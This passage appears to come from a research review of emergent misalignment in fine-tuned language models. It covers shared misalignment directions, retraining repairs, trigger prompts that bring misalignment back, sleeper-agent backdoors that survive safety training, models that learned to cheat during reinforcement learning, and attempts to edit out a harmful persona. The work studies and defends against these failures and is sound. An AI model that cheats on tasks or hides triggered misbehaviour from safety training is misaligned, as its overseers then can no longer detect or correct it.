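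Projecting one model's misalignment direction out at every layer lowered its misalignment from 17 to 0.25 percent, while projecting it out at a single layer lowered it only to 4 percent. Projecting the same direction out of other models reduced their misalignment by 90 percent in one case and 78 percent in another. All the models were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model, so these results show that fine-tuning the same model on different data can produce a shared direction for misalignment, but they don't show that every language model has the same one.

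The agreement may extend to the components that write the direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

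They next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers, which makes this a fairer control than many localization studies use. Five heads clearly account for much of the effect in two of the models, though some misalignment remained in all three. The test covered only nine prompts. All three directions also came from the same example answers, which the medical model had written, so the three rankings could look more alike than they are.

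Every model in that comparison learned from bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the direction still matched when the training data looked different. They compared models trained on advice, on insecure code, and on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversational data as programming tasks with the same content. These are the average cosine similarities between directions:

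| Starting model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

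The directions for medical advice and for odd taste in music are very similar, but the similarity disappears when the taste in music appears inside Python functions. Much of the agreement that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore come from the training data's shared conversational format.

Li and colleagues also tried using one model's direction to repair another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Projecting out its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but projecting out the code-trained model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 percent.

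It isn't obvious why the rate should rise, since removing one direction leaves the component along any direction at right angles to it unchanged. The direction from the code model presumably contains many things besides misalignment, and one of them may have helped keep the medical model's answers harmless. It is also possible that removing almost anything of that size would have raised the rate, because the reported comparison didn't include a random direction. Either way, someone editing a model can't assume that a direction from one misaligned model is safe to remove from another.

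### Near and far from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they took the original model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them to get a centre, $\mu$. For each of 822 test prompts with activation $x$, they computed the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(x, \mu)$$

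All of this happens before any harmful training. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

This is good evidence that the harm is predictably uneven, but individual answers are harder to predict than a correlation of −0.73 implies. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins' averages, which hides most of the variation between prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern held in many other layers.

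Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also use a model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the subject of a question from the task. Misalignment spread quite evenly across subjects, but less evenly across tasks. For instance, models trained to be bad tutors were much worse on tutoring prompts in every subject than models trained to write bad critiques.

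Li and colleagues use the distance pattern to argue that misaligned models have not acquired a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, but this misleadingly suggests that harm didn't depend on distance, because the correlations in Olmo (−0.66) and Gemma 3 (+0.69) nearly cancel. The results do show that models prompted to be evil behave differently from fine-tuned ones, since the fine-tuned versions of the same four models all had clearly negative correlations. They don't rule out a role for personas in the fine-tuned models, because a character could well come out more strongly in some situations than in others.

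### Why training doesn't stay narrow

In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that when a model is trained on bad medical advice, it is harder to limit the effect to medical advice than to make the model broadly misaligned.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest why. Pretraining has already given the model characters who would offer bad advice. Making such a character more active immediately raises the probability of the training answers, which reduces the training loss. The character also does many other bad things, but training doesn't penalize them because every example is about medicine.

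A small calculation shows how this could favour the broad solution. Suppose that giving bad medical advice requires raising the toxic persona by 4. Fine-tuning can add an amount $c$ on every question, and an amount $g$ multiplied by $m$, a feature that measures how medical the question is. If $m$ is 0.5 on all the training questions, the loss is lowest when

$$c + 0.5\,g = 4$$

The narrow solution, $c = 0$ and $g = 8$, and the broad one, $c = 4$ and $g = 0$, satisfy this equally well. But gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much it affects the output, so $c$ grows twice as fast as $g$. Starting from zero, training ends at $c = 3.2$ and $g = 1.6$. A question with no medical content then gets 3.2 of the toxic persona, and a medical one gets 4.

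So a model can learn a mostly broad change that is still somewhat stronger near the training data, which is roughly what the experiments find. But if $m$ were 2 on the training questions, training would end at $c = 0.8$ and $g = 1.6$, and only a fifth of the change would reach unrelated questions. Real networks are far more complicated, but the format of the data could plausibly matter in this way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, converting data from conversation to code, or from code to conversation, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half on average.

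There is some direct evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules to see if any would fit the model to the narrow data without making it broadly misaligned. None gave clearly better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They tested only one fine-tuning task, so other methods might still succeed, such as adding good answers on other subjects to the training data.

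### Shared features and different directions

The findings about a shared toxic persona and those about unrelated directions can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Suppose three coordinates describe how training changes a model: the toxic persona, a habit of giving reckless advice, and something specific to writing bad code. If advice training moves a model by (1, 3, 0) and code training moves it by (1, 0, 3), both raise the toxic persona by the same amount, but the cosine similarity between the two changes is only 0.1. An SAE could pick out the shared feature, while someone who compared the two average changes would conclude that the models had little in common.

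This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the toxic persona was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the code-trained ones, although those had the most unusual pattern of features. The reconciliation is possible but not established, because Li and colleagues worked with different models and nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same ones. It also explains only why a direction would fail to transfer. In the example, projecting the code direction out of the advice model lowers the toxic persona from 1 to 0.9, which doesn't explain why misalignment would triple.

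The evidence that features from pretraining can control misalignment seems fairly strong, and now includes steering in both directions in five models from four families. It also seems fairly strong for the claim that models trained on similar kinds of advice, from the same starting point, end up with similar directions. The comparison with code-trained models contradicts the idea of a single direction for misalignment in general. The harms also vary too much between models and between questions to fit the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with one evil character who behaves the same way everywhere.

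An editor would therefore need to compute directions from the model being repaired, choose the ones that best remove the behaviour rather than the ones that best cause it, and measure each kind of harm separately. The editor would also have to subtract the feature every time the model runs, because this doesn't change the fine-tuned weights. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred good examples, which does change the weights, was enough to bring misalignment scores back to almost zero.

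## Whether brief retraining removes misalignment or hides it

The simplest way to repair a misaligned model is to train it a little more on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120.) The misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, all of it from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

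The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a wider set of bad behaviours, every score fell, but some were still above baseline after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature became less active but didn't return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original domain come closer to reversing the harmful training, while those from another domain mainly suppress its spread to other subjects. They also warn that their results concern only emergent misalignment, not misaligned behaviour in general.

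Later work supports both the result and the warning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* misaligned Qwen2.5 14B with 12 different narrow datasets and retrained each version on 12 different sets of good data. Most of the good datasets reduced misalignment to a low rate, whether or not they resembled the data that had caused it, and the pattern was the same in two smaller models. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), however, tried to repair versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 that researchers had deliberately made unsafe, and most retraining methods had only a limited effect. In one case, retraining Llama also cut its average score on general abilities from 77.5 to 55.8. Broad misalignment may be easier to reverse when it is a side effect of narrow training than when the model was trained directly to give unsafe answers.

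### A difference in length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had made the model immune.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. This could matter because 40 long answers can give a model many more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They report similar trends for medical advice.

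The paper's abstract and main text describe this result differently. The abstract says that rapid re-alignment, which happens in the second round of training, largely disappears once length is controlled. The main text emphasizes that a re-aligned model can become misaligned again in the third round. The figure for the length-matched runs fits the main text better, since its loosely worded caption still describes re-alignment happening soon. The text gives no misalignment rates for these runs, so it is unclear whether recovery slowed, or by how much. The length control does seem to have removed the model's apparent immunity to becoming misaligned again.

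### What the good examples need to contain

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, provides a better test of whether recovery depends on length. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples, which made 28.5 percent of its answers to 56 test questions misaligned. Each version then received 107 more training steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. These are averages over three training runs, with the quality of answers to new medical questions scored out of 100:

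| Further training | Misaligned answers (%) | Medical answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9 | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5 | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4 | about 75 |

The rewriter had instructions to keep each correction within 25 percent of the length of the bad answer it replaced, and Epifano chose chat examples whose answers were about as long as the corrections. A difference in length therefore can't explain the fall from 28.5 to 2.4 percent. But Epifano used 1,712 examples, about 12 times as many as Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't show that recovery would still occur within a few dozen examples if answer lengths were matched.

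Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrections of the particular answers the model had learned. Retraining on ordinary chat also helped but left about half the misalignment in place. A plausible reason is that correct medical advice directly contradicts the bad advice, while the problem wouldn't show up in many ordinary chats.

In a separate set of experiments, Epifano changed the harmful dataset before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered misalignment only from 28.5 to 26.8 percent, but replacing the same answers with corrections lowered it to 19.5 percent. Deleting half the bad answers lowered it to 26.3 percent, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1 percent. Rewording bad answers while keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit. Epifano also had the rewriter answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as bicycles and pets, as a careful, harm-avoiding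 assistant. These answers had no measurable advantage over ordinary good ones, so correct advice seems to be enough.

The repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the original, which scored 85.5 for quality. Multiple-choice medical tests barely detected this damage. Every version scored within one point of the original, though the quality of their written answers differed by more than 50 points. Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive further training, or whether prompts that resembled the bad data would bring the misalignment back.

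### Prompts that bring misalignment back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. They asked it the usual eight questions, then asked them again with a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the requested format resembled the harmful training data.

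They also studied methods that developers use during the harmful training itself. One is to mix good examples into the bad data. Another is to reframe the bad behaviour as something the user asked for, either with varied explanations or with one fixed system prompt, which researchers call an inoculation prompt. The idea is that a model told to misbehave has less reason to become the kind of character that misbehaves unprompted. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

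| Repair | Model | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 good chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Python-string format | at most 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Python-string format | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | Python-string format | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom wording | near 0 | 7.1 |
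| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

The trigger had a very large effect when the researchers mixed the data and a tiny one when they retrained the model afterwards. If the 0.41 percent covers all three training runs, it comes from about 10 answers out of 2,400. A GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent good chats gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time with the same trigger. Later retraining therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment, even on prompts that resembled the harmful data. The remainder appears to be real, since GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and so did a run with a different set of good chats. But the paper's claim that common repairs can hide misalignment fits data mixing much better than retraining.

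The result for teaching material also changes how to interpret Betley and colleagues' security-course control. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data do give misaligned answers, but mainly when the question uses similar classroom wording. With this wording, GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

Some triggers are easy to guess. GPT-4o was trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, and the fish recipes made up 20 percent of the data. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Other triggers are much harder to guess. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", but telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also make it claim to be Hitler. A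 second inoculation prompt didn't have this problem, and only prompts close to it in wording or meaning brought the persona back.

### Why the order of training matters

The earlier toy calculation can also explain why mixing leaves so much more behind than retraining. In that calculation, bad medical advice raised the toxic persona by $c = 3.2$ on every question and by a further $g = 1.6$ multiplied by $m$, which measures how medical the question is. The training questions had $m = 0.5$, which gave the total of 4 required for bad advice. Good answers require a total of 0. Training on good answers to the same medical questions changes $c$ and $g$ in the same two-to-one ratio as before, so both return to 0. On questions with no medical content, $m$ is 0, so training can reduce $c$ but cannot change $g$.

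Mixing is different because the bad examples remain in the data. The model has to reach a total of 0 on ordinary questions and 4 on medical ones at the same time, and only $c = 0$ and $g = 8$ achieves both:

| Training | $c$ | $g$ | Persona on ordinary questions | Persona on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Then good medical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
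| Then good chats on other subjects | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bad medical advice mixed with good chats | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 |

This is why either removal or suppression can produce a low rate of misalignment on ordinary prompts. In the last three rows, the persona is at 0 on ordinary questions, but only good medical advice has removed what the bad advice taught. Dubiński and colleagues give much the same explanation, without the numbers. They propose that harmful training changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the repairs mostly act on the general ones.

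The table also fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that good examples from the original domain reverse harmful training more fully. But the toy model simplifies real training. In Epifano's experiments, half the harmful dataset was already ordinary chat, yet 28.5 percent of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The toy model predicts none, because it assumes training continues until the network fits all the data perfectly.

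### Conditional behaviour that survives safety training

Researchers had worried about this kind of failure before anyone discovered emergent misalignment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

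In the toy model, a sleeper agent is like the last row of the table. It already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so ordinary safety training has no error to correct and leaves $g$ at 8. Adversarial training can reduce $g$ only if the search finds prompts that at least partly resemble the trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues installed their triggers on purpose, so their experiment showed that such behaviour can persist but not that it arises by accident. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that suggests it does. Nobody planted a trigger in that study, but models learned to cheat on tasks in a realistic reinforcement learning setup and became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. Up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained in tests where the model had to carry out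 tasks as an agent, which the safety training hadn't covered.

This is more worrying than the 0.41 percent left after retraining GPT-4o, because developers increasingly use models as agents and wouldn't consider such work an unusual context. An obvious remedy is to include agentic tasks in the safety training, but this works only for contexts the developer thinks of.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that an inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Their models learned from their own answers, including the reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated parts of this setup, the inoculation prompt still triggered misaligned answers, but less often. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the prompt 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6 percent after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent after training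 on answers with written reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier run without it. Most of that drop may not come from the reasoning, since training on the same answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3 percent.

Triggers are hard to remove, possibly because they use parts of the model that it needs for other purposes. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Théo Lasnier and colleagues examined models that switch languages when given a trigger. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. Deleting those heads would probably damage the model's ordinary ability to choose a language.

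### Telling removal from suppression

To find out whether retraining removed the misalignment or only suppressed it, a developer needs tests that compare the retrained model with one that was never misaligned. The two should behave the same on these tests if the misalignment is gone, and differently if it is only suppressed. More testing on the same questions would not be enough. Even if none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate on those questions could still be almost 0.4 percent, and the result would not show how the model responds to other prompts.

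The easiest such test uses prompts that resemble the harmful training data. Developers can copy the data's format, subject and instructions if they have it. Otherwise they would have to guess what to imitate, and a model that passes might still respond to a trigger nobody tried.

Developers can also test for hidden misalignment by measuring relearning speed, which doesn't require guessing a trigger. The developer takes the repaired model and one never trained on harmful data, fine-tunes both on a little of it, and compares how quickly they become misaligned. The rates should be about the same if the repair returned the model to its original state, but the repaired model should become misaligned faster if some of the misalignment remained. The comparison is necessary because enough bad advice also misaligns an ordinary chat model, so relapse alone is not evidence that a repair only hid the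 misalignment. For the same reason, the relapse that Rao and colleagues saw after matching the lengths of the answers doesn't show that their repair had only hidden it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides fairly strong evidence that retraining doesn't restore the original model, even when the two give similar answers. Its experiments trained models towards a behaviour, then back, then towards it again, and controlled for how the models were behaving at the start of the third stage. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models changed in the third. After models with emergent misalignment had been repaired, a few steps of harmful training brought back the broad misalignment. The experiments don't show what remains after retraining, which could be a bias towards the toxic persona or just familiarity with the style of the harmful data.

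Some repairs last longer than others. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compared several training methods by retraining the repaired models towards the bad behaviour. A method called PEARL was the most resistant, both for emergent misalignment and for a behaviour triggered by a cue in multiple-choice questions. The ranking of the methods mostly held when the learning rate was four times lower or five times higher, but at the higher rate they all did much worse on the triggered behaviour.

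Researchers can also look for traces of misalignment inside the model. The toxic persona feature stayed above its original level after retraining on health advice, which suggests that this repair was incomplete. But a return to the original level would not prove that the repair was complete, because the misalignment could depend on other features or appear only with a trigger. Changes in the weights may be even harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which their LoRA adapters moved during training, and it fluctuated in much the same way whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

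## Cutting a persona subspace out of a misaligned model

If harmful training makes a model misaligned by activating a persona it already had, someone could find that persona in advance and remove it. Nadaf tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in July 2026, removing the persona from activations and from weights, both during harmful training and afterwards. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether editing can remove a bad disposition, though it comes from one author and covers one model.

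### Finding the subspace before any harmful training

Researchers usually compute a persona vector from answers that differ in content, so the vector can pick up those differences too. Nadaf avoided this by keeping the answer fixed. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processed it twice under two other system prompts. One described the answer's writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other described the writer as cautious and helpful. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracted the cautious average from the reckless one. Because the tokens were identical, the difference had to come from the prompts.

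Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each subject. To compare subjects $a$ and $b$, put their directions into the columns of two matrices, $U_a$ and $U_b$, with the columns of each at right angles and of length 1. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^{\mathsf T}U_b\rVert_F^2$$

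which means squaring every entry of the product, adding them up and dividing by four. The result is 1 if both sets of directions span the same subspace and 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with 5,120 numbers would overlap by about 0.0008. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, so the model represents a reckless writer in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. Differences in writing style overlapped even more across subjects, but the persona directions lay mostly outside the style directions.

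For the experiments, Nadaf used a version of this subspace with up to four directions at each of three of the model's 48 layers (18, 24 and 30).

### Removing it during training and adding it without training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations at those three layers. The projection applied to every token throughout training, and Nadaf switched it off before testing the model. These are the results of this and three related experiments, all with the same test questions and the same judging model:

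| Use of the subspace | Misaligned answers (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected out of activations during harmful training | 0.0 | 27.7 without projection, 27.5 with a random subspace |
| Main direction added to the original model | 45.4 | 0.0 with a random vector |
| Projected out of a misaligned model's activations | 17.7 | 27.9 without projection, 28.2 with a random subspace |
| Blocked in the weight gradient during harmful training | 26.6 | 26.7 without blocking |

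The drop to zero is far too large to be noise. It also occurred when Nadaf trained on the data for a second pass (0.02 percent, compared with 25.3 percent without projection) and when the harmful data recommended extreme sports instead. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, but removing that overlap before projecting made no difference.

The random subspace is a weaker control than it looks. It has the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model probably uses them very little, so removing them may change almost nothing. Nadaf didn't test a subspace that the model uses as much as the persona one.

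A more serious problem is that the projected model didn't give risky financial advice either. The share of financial questions on which it behaved as trained fell from 90.2 percent to zero, while the largest drop Nadaf had set as acceptable was 5 points. The judge scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would have lowered both. The experiment therefore can't show whether the projection blocked a broad disposition or stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data. Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice may itself be part of the disposition.

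Another possible explanation is that the projection worked like preventative steering. Suppose the original model's activations measure −3 along the reckless direction, where negative values mean caution. Projecting them to 0 during training has the same effect as adding 3, and when the projection stops, they drop back by 3. That could suppress bad advice on every subject, including finance. Nadaf confirmed that the original model's activations have a measurable component in the subspace, but it is a guess that this component is on the cautious side.

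In the injection experiment, Nadaf steered the original model along the subspace's main direction without fine-tuning it. The dose is the length of the added vector divided by the length of a typical activation at the same layer. Misalignment was 0.3 percent at a dose of 0.15, 5.6 percent at 0.2, and 45.4 percent at 0.3. At 0.3, 98 percent of answers were still coherent, but at 0.5, fewer than 5 percent were.

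So a direction found before any harmful training can produce broad misalignment. This is less surprising than the prevention result, because the direction came from prompts that described a reckless writer, and adding it may have much the same effect as putting that description in the prompt.

### Removing it from a model that is already misaligned

Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only 36 percent of the misalignment, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 52 percent. Nadaf says the remaining misalignment could come from other routes, or the projection may have been too weak.

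The projection itself may be flawed. It covered 3 of 48 layers, so later layers could write the persona back into the residual stream. The choice of directions also matters. Soligo and colleagues removed much more misalignment by projecting out one direction at one layer, but they had computed that direction from the misaligned model itself. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied a Qwen2.5 32B model trained on bad medical advice. Projecting out the model's own misalignment direction over a band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Doing so at every layer lowered it to 3.1 percent but made the answers less coherent. Projecting out a direction from a model trained on insecure code didn't remove the misalignment.

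Directions computed in advance may miss part of what harmful training changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from an aligned Llama 3.3 70B and used it to steer a version misaligned by training on risky financial advice. Two ways of applying the vector raised the model's honesty score from 46.2 percent to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, above the aligned model's 56.3 percent, but reduced misalignment only from 40.7 percent to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

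Removing a harmful persona also wouldn't necessarily restore the good features that harmful training weakens. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment by strengthening such features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports the same result for several of the 1,000 SAE features that had weakened most.

### Low-dimensional to read, hard to reach where it is written

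In the experiment on weight gradients, Nadaf used the same subspace and the same kind of harmful training. He trained a LoRA adapter on only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of each gradient that would have made them write more along the persona directions. The model became just as misaligned as it did without this filter. Grant and colleagues had similarly removed the training signal along an evil vector, and this had no effect.

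A residual stream with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is the persona, which later layers read. Before harmful training, an early layer writes 1 to the second coordinate, and a middle layer copies the second coordinate into the first. Harmful training can raise the persona from 1 to 5 by making the early layer write 5, without changing the middle layer's weights.

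In this example, the whole weight change points along the second coordinate, so preventing the weights from changing along the first coordinate has no effect, and neither does removing that coordinate from the finished change. Projecting the first coordinate out of the activations during training does work, because a larger output from the early layer then no longer makes the harmful answers more likely. A disposition can therefore be low-dimensional in the activations that later layers use, even though the weight changes that produce it lie in other directions and other layers.

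Soligo and colleagues' misaligned models give some evidence for this picture. According to Nadaf, the rank-one weight change that misaligned one of them wrote a direction with a similarity of only 0.04 to the misalignment direction in the activations. The differences it caused in later layers were closer to the misalignment direction, with a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. This is consistent with the weight change causing misalignment indirectly, although projecting the misalignment direction out of the weight change still lowered misalignment from 17 to 13 percent.

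Full fine-tuning can also spread the change over many directions. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight change from training on bad medical advice and kept only its largest components. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components, approaching its full rate at 256.

Training can change the model along the persona directions when no other directions are available. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5 percent of the time and was much worse at the narrow task.

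### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights. No judge read any answers from the edited models. Instead, Nadaf took a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ to each question $q$ and computed the margin

$$M = \log p(a^+ \mid q) - \log p(a^- \mid q)$$

A rise of 4 in the margin makes the misaligned answer about 55 times more likely relative to the aligned one. But the margin averaged −79 in the original model, so the misaligned answer could still almost never appear after such a rise. The changes in tendency that these experiments measure may therefore be much too small to show up in behaviour.

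**Subtracting the persona from the weight change.** Nadaf took three published models that other researchers had misaligned by fine-tuning them on medical, financial and sports advice. From each, Nadaf removed the part of the fine-tuning update that wrote along the persona directions. This did not clearly lower the misalignment margin more than the narrow-task margin in any of the models. The removed part was only 0.3 percent of the weight change, and a random 12-dimensional subspace of the same kind would hold about 0.2 percent. As in the three-number example, harmful training had hardly written along these directions. This is the only one of the three edits that Nadaf applied to misaligned models.

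**Separating a disposition from a capability.** An editor would like to remove a model's tendency to be bad while keeping its ability to write a villain. Nadaf computed one set of directions by describing the assistant as misaligned or aligned, and another by asking a helpful assistant to quote a villain or a neutral character. Almost all of the first set lay outside the second, which suggested that the tendency and the ability might be separable. But projecting out the part of the first set that lay outside the second lowered the misalignment margin by only 0.23 and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46.

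Those effects are small, and the difference between them is uncertain. Nadaf also made this edit to the original model, which had given no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Because that model had little misalignment to remove, the result is weak evidence about whether the edit would repair a misaligned model.

**Projecting the persona out of the writing matrices.** Nadaf projected the persona out of the attention and MLP output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30, again in the original model. To test whether this had removed the disposition or only suppressed it, Nadaf injected the persona direction into the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should take a larger dose, or each increase in dose should have less effect.

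Neither happened. In both the original and the edited model, the margin had risen by at least 4 at a dose of 0.15, the second-lowest tested. Over the whole dose range, it rose about 21 percent faster in the edited model. A random direction had almost no effect. Nadaf then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, and about 97 percent of the result lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

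Nadaf didn't train the model after the edit, so the persona didn't grow back. The edit covered 6 of the model's 96 writing matrices, and the other 90 could still write the persona into the stream. Arditi and colleagues' method for removing a direction through the weights edits every writing matrix, along with the embeddings.

Even a complete edit would probably have failed the injection test. Injection puts the direction into the stream after the writing matrices, so it tests whether later layers still respond to the persona. Editing the writing matrices doesn't change that response. Re-injection is therefore a useful test of durability, because it detects machinery that further training could reconnect. But a model that fails the test won't necessarily misbehave without an injection. In the earlier experiment, the dose of 0.15 produced misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

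Nadaf also tested whether a prompt could bring the disposition back in the edited model, as in conditional misalignment. The main text reports that the margin passed the threshold under a trigger prompt, but the appendix says it didn't, so this result can't support a conclusion either way.

All three edits assume that the directions in which a model reads a persona are also the ones to delete from the outputs of its weight matrices. Nadaf acknowledges that their failure counts against this one approach and not against weight editing in general. A better starting point might be to ask which weights affect the persona reading:

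$$\nabla_\theta \,\langle h(\theta; x),\, \hat{u}\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer and $\hat{u}$ is the persona direction there. The gradient measures how a small change to each weight $\theta$ would change the persona coordinate on input $x$. In the three-number example, it would identify the early layer as well as the middle one. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, but Nadaf hasn't yet built an edit from it.

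### The weight directions that misaligned models share

Harmful fine-tunes change a model's weights in partly similar ways. Nadaf reports that Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. Nadaf found eight shared directions in the updates of the three published misaligned models. Nadaf also ran a new harmful fine-tune and measured its update in the part of each adapter that determines what it writes. Of that update, 17.1 percent lay in the shared subspace, compared with 0.16 percent expected by chance.

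The shared subspace looks like a much better target than the persona directions, but it isn't clear that misalignment depends on it. When Nadaf blocked it during training, the share of the update inside it fell to 0.08 percent. The misalignment margin fell by only 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace, and judged misalignment went from 22.6 to 20.9 percent. So training could produce nearly as much misalignment with almost none of the update in that subspace. The block also made the model considerably worse at portraying a bad character on request. The margin for that fell from 9.3 to 3.5, while blocking a random subspace left it at 9.6.

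Nadaf never removed the shared subspace from a model that was already misaligned. Removing it might have a larger effect than blocking it during training did, because a finished model can't compensate by learning in other directions.

### Whether training replaces a blocked route

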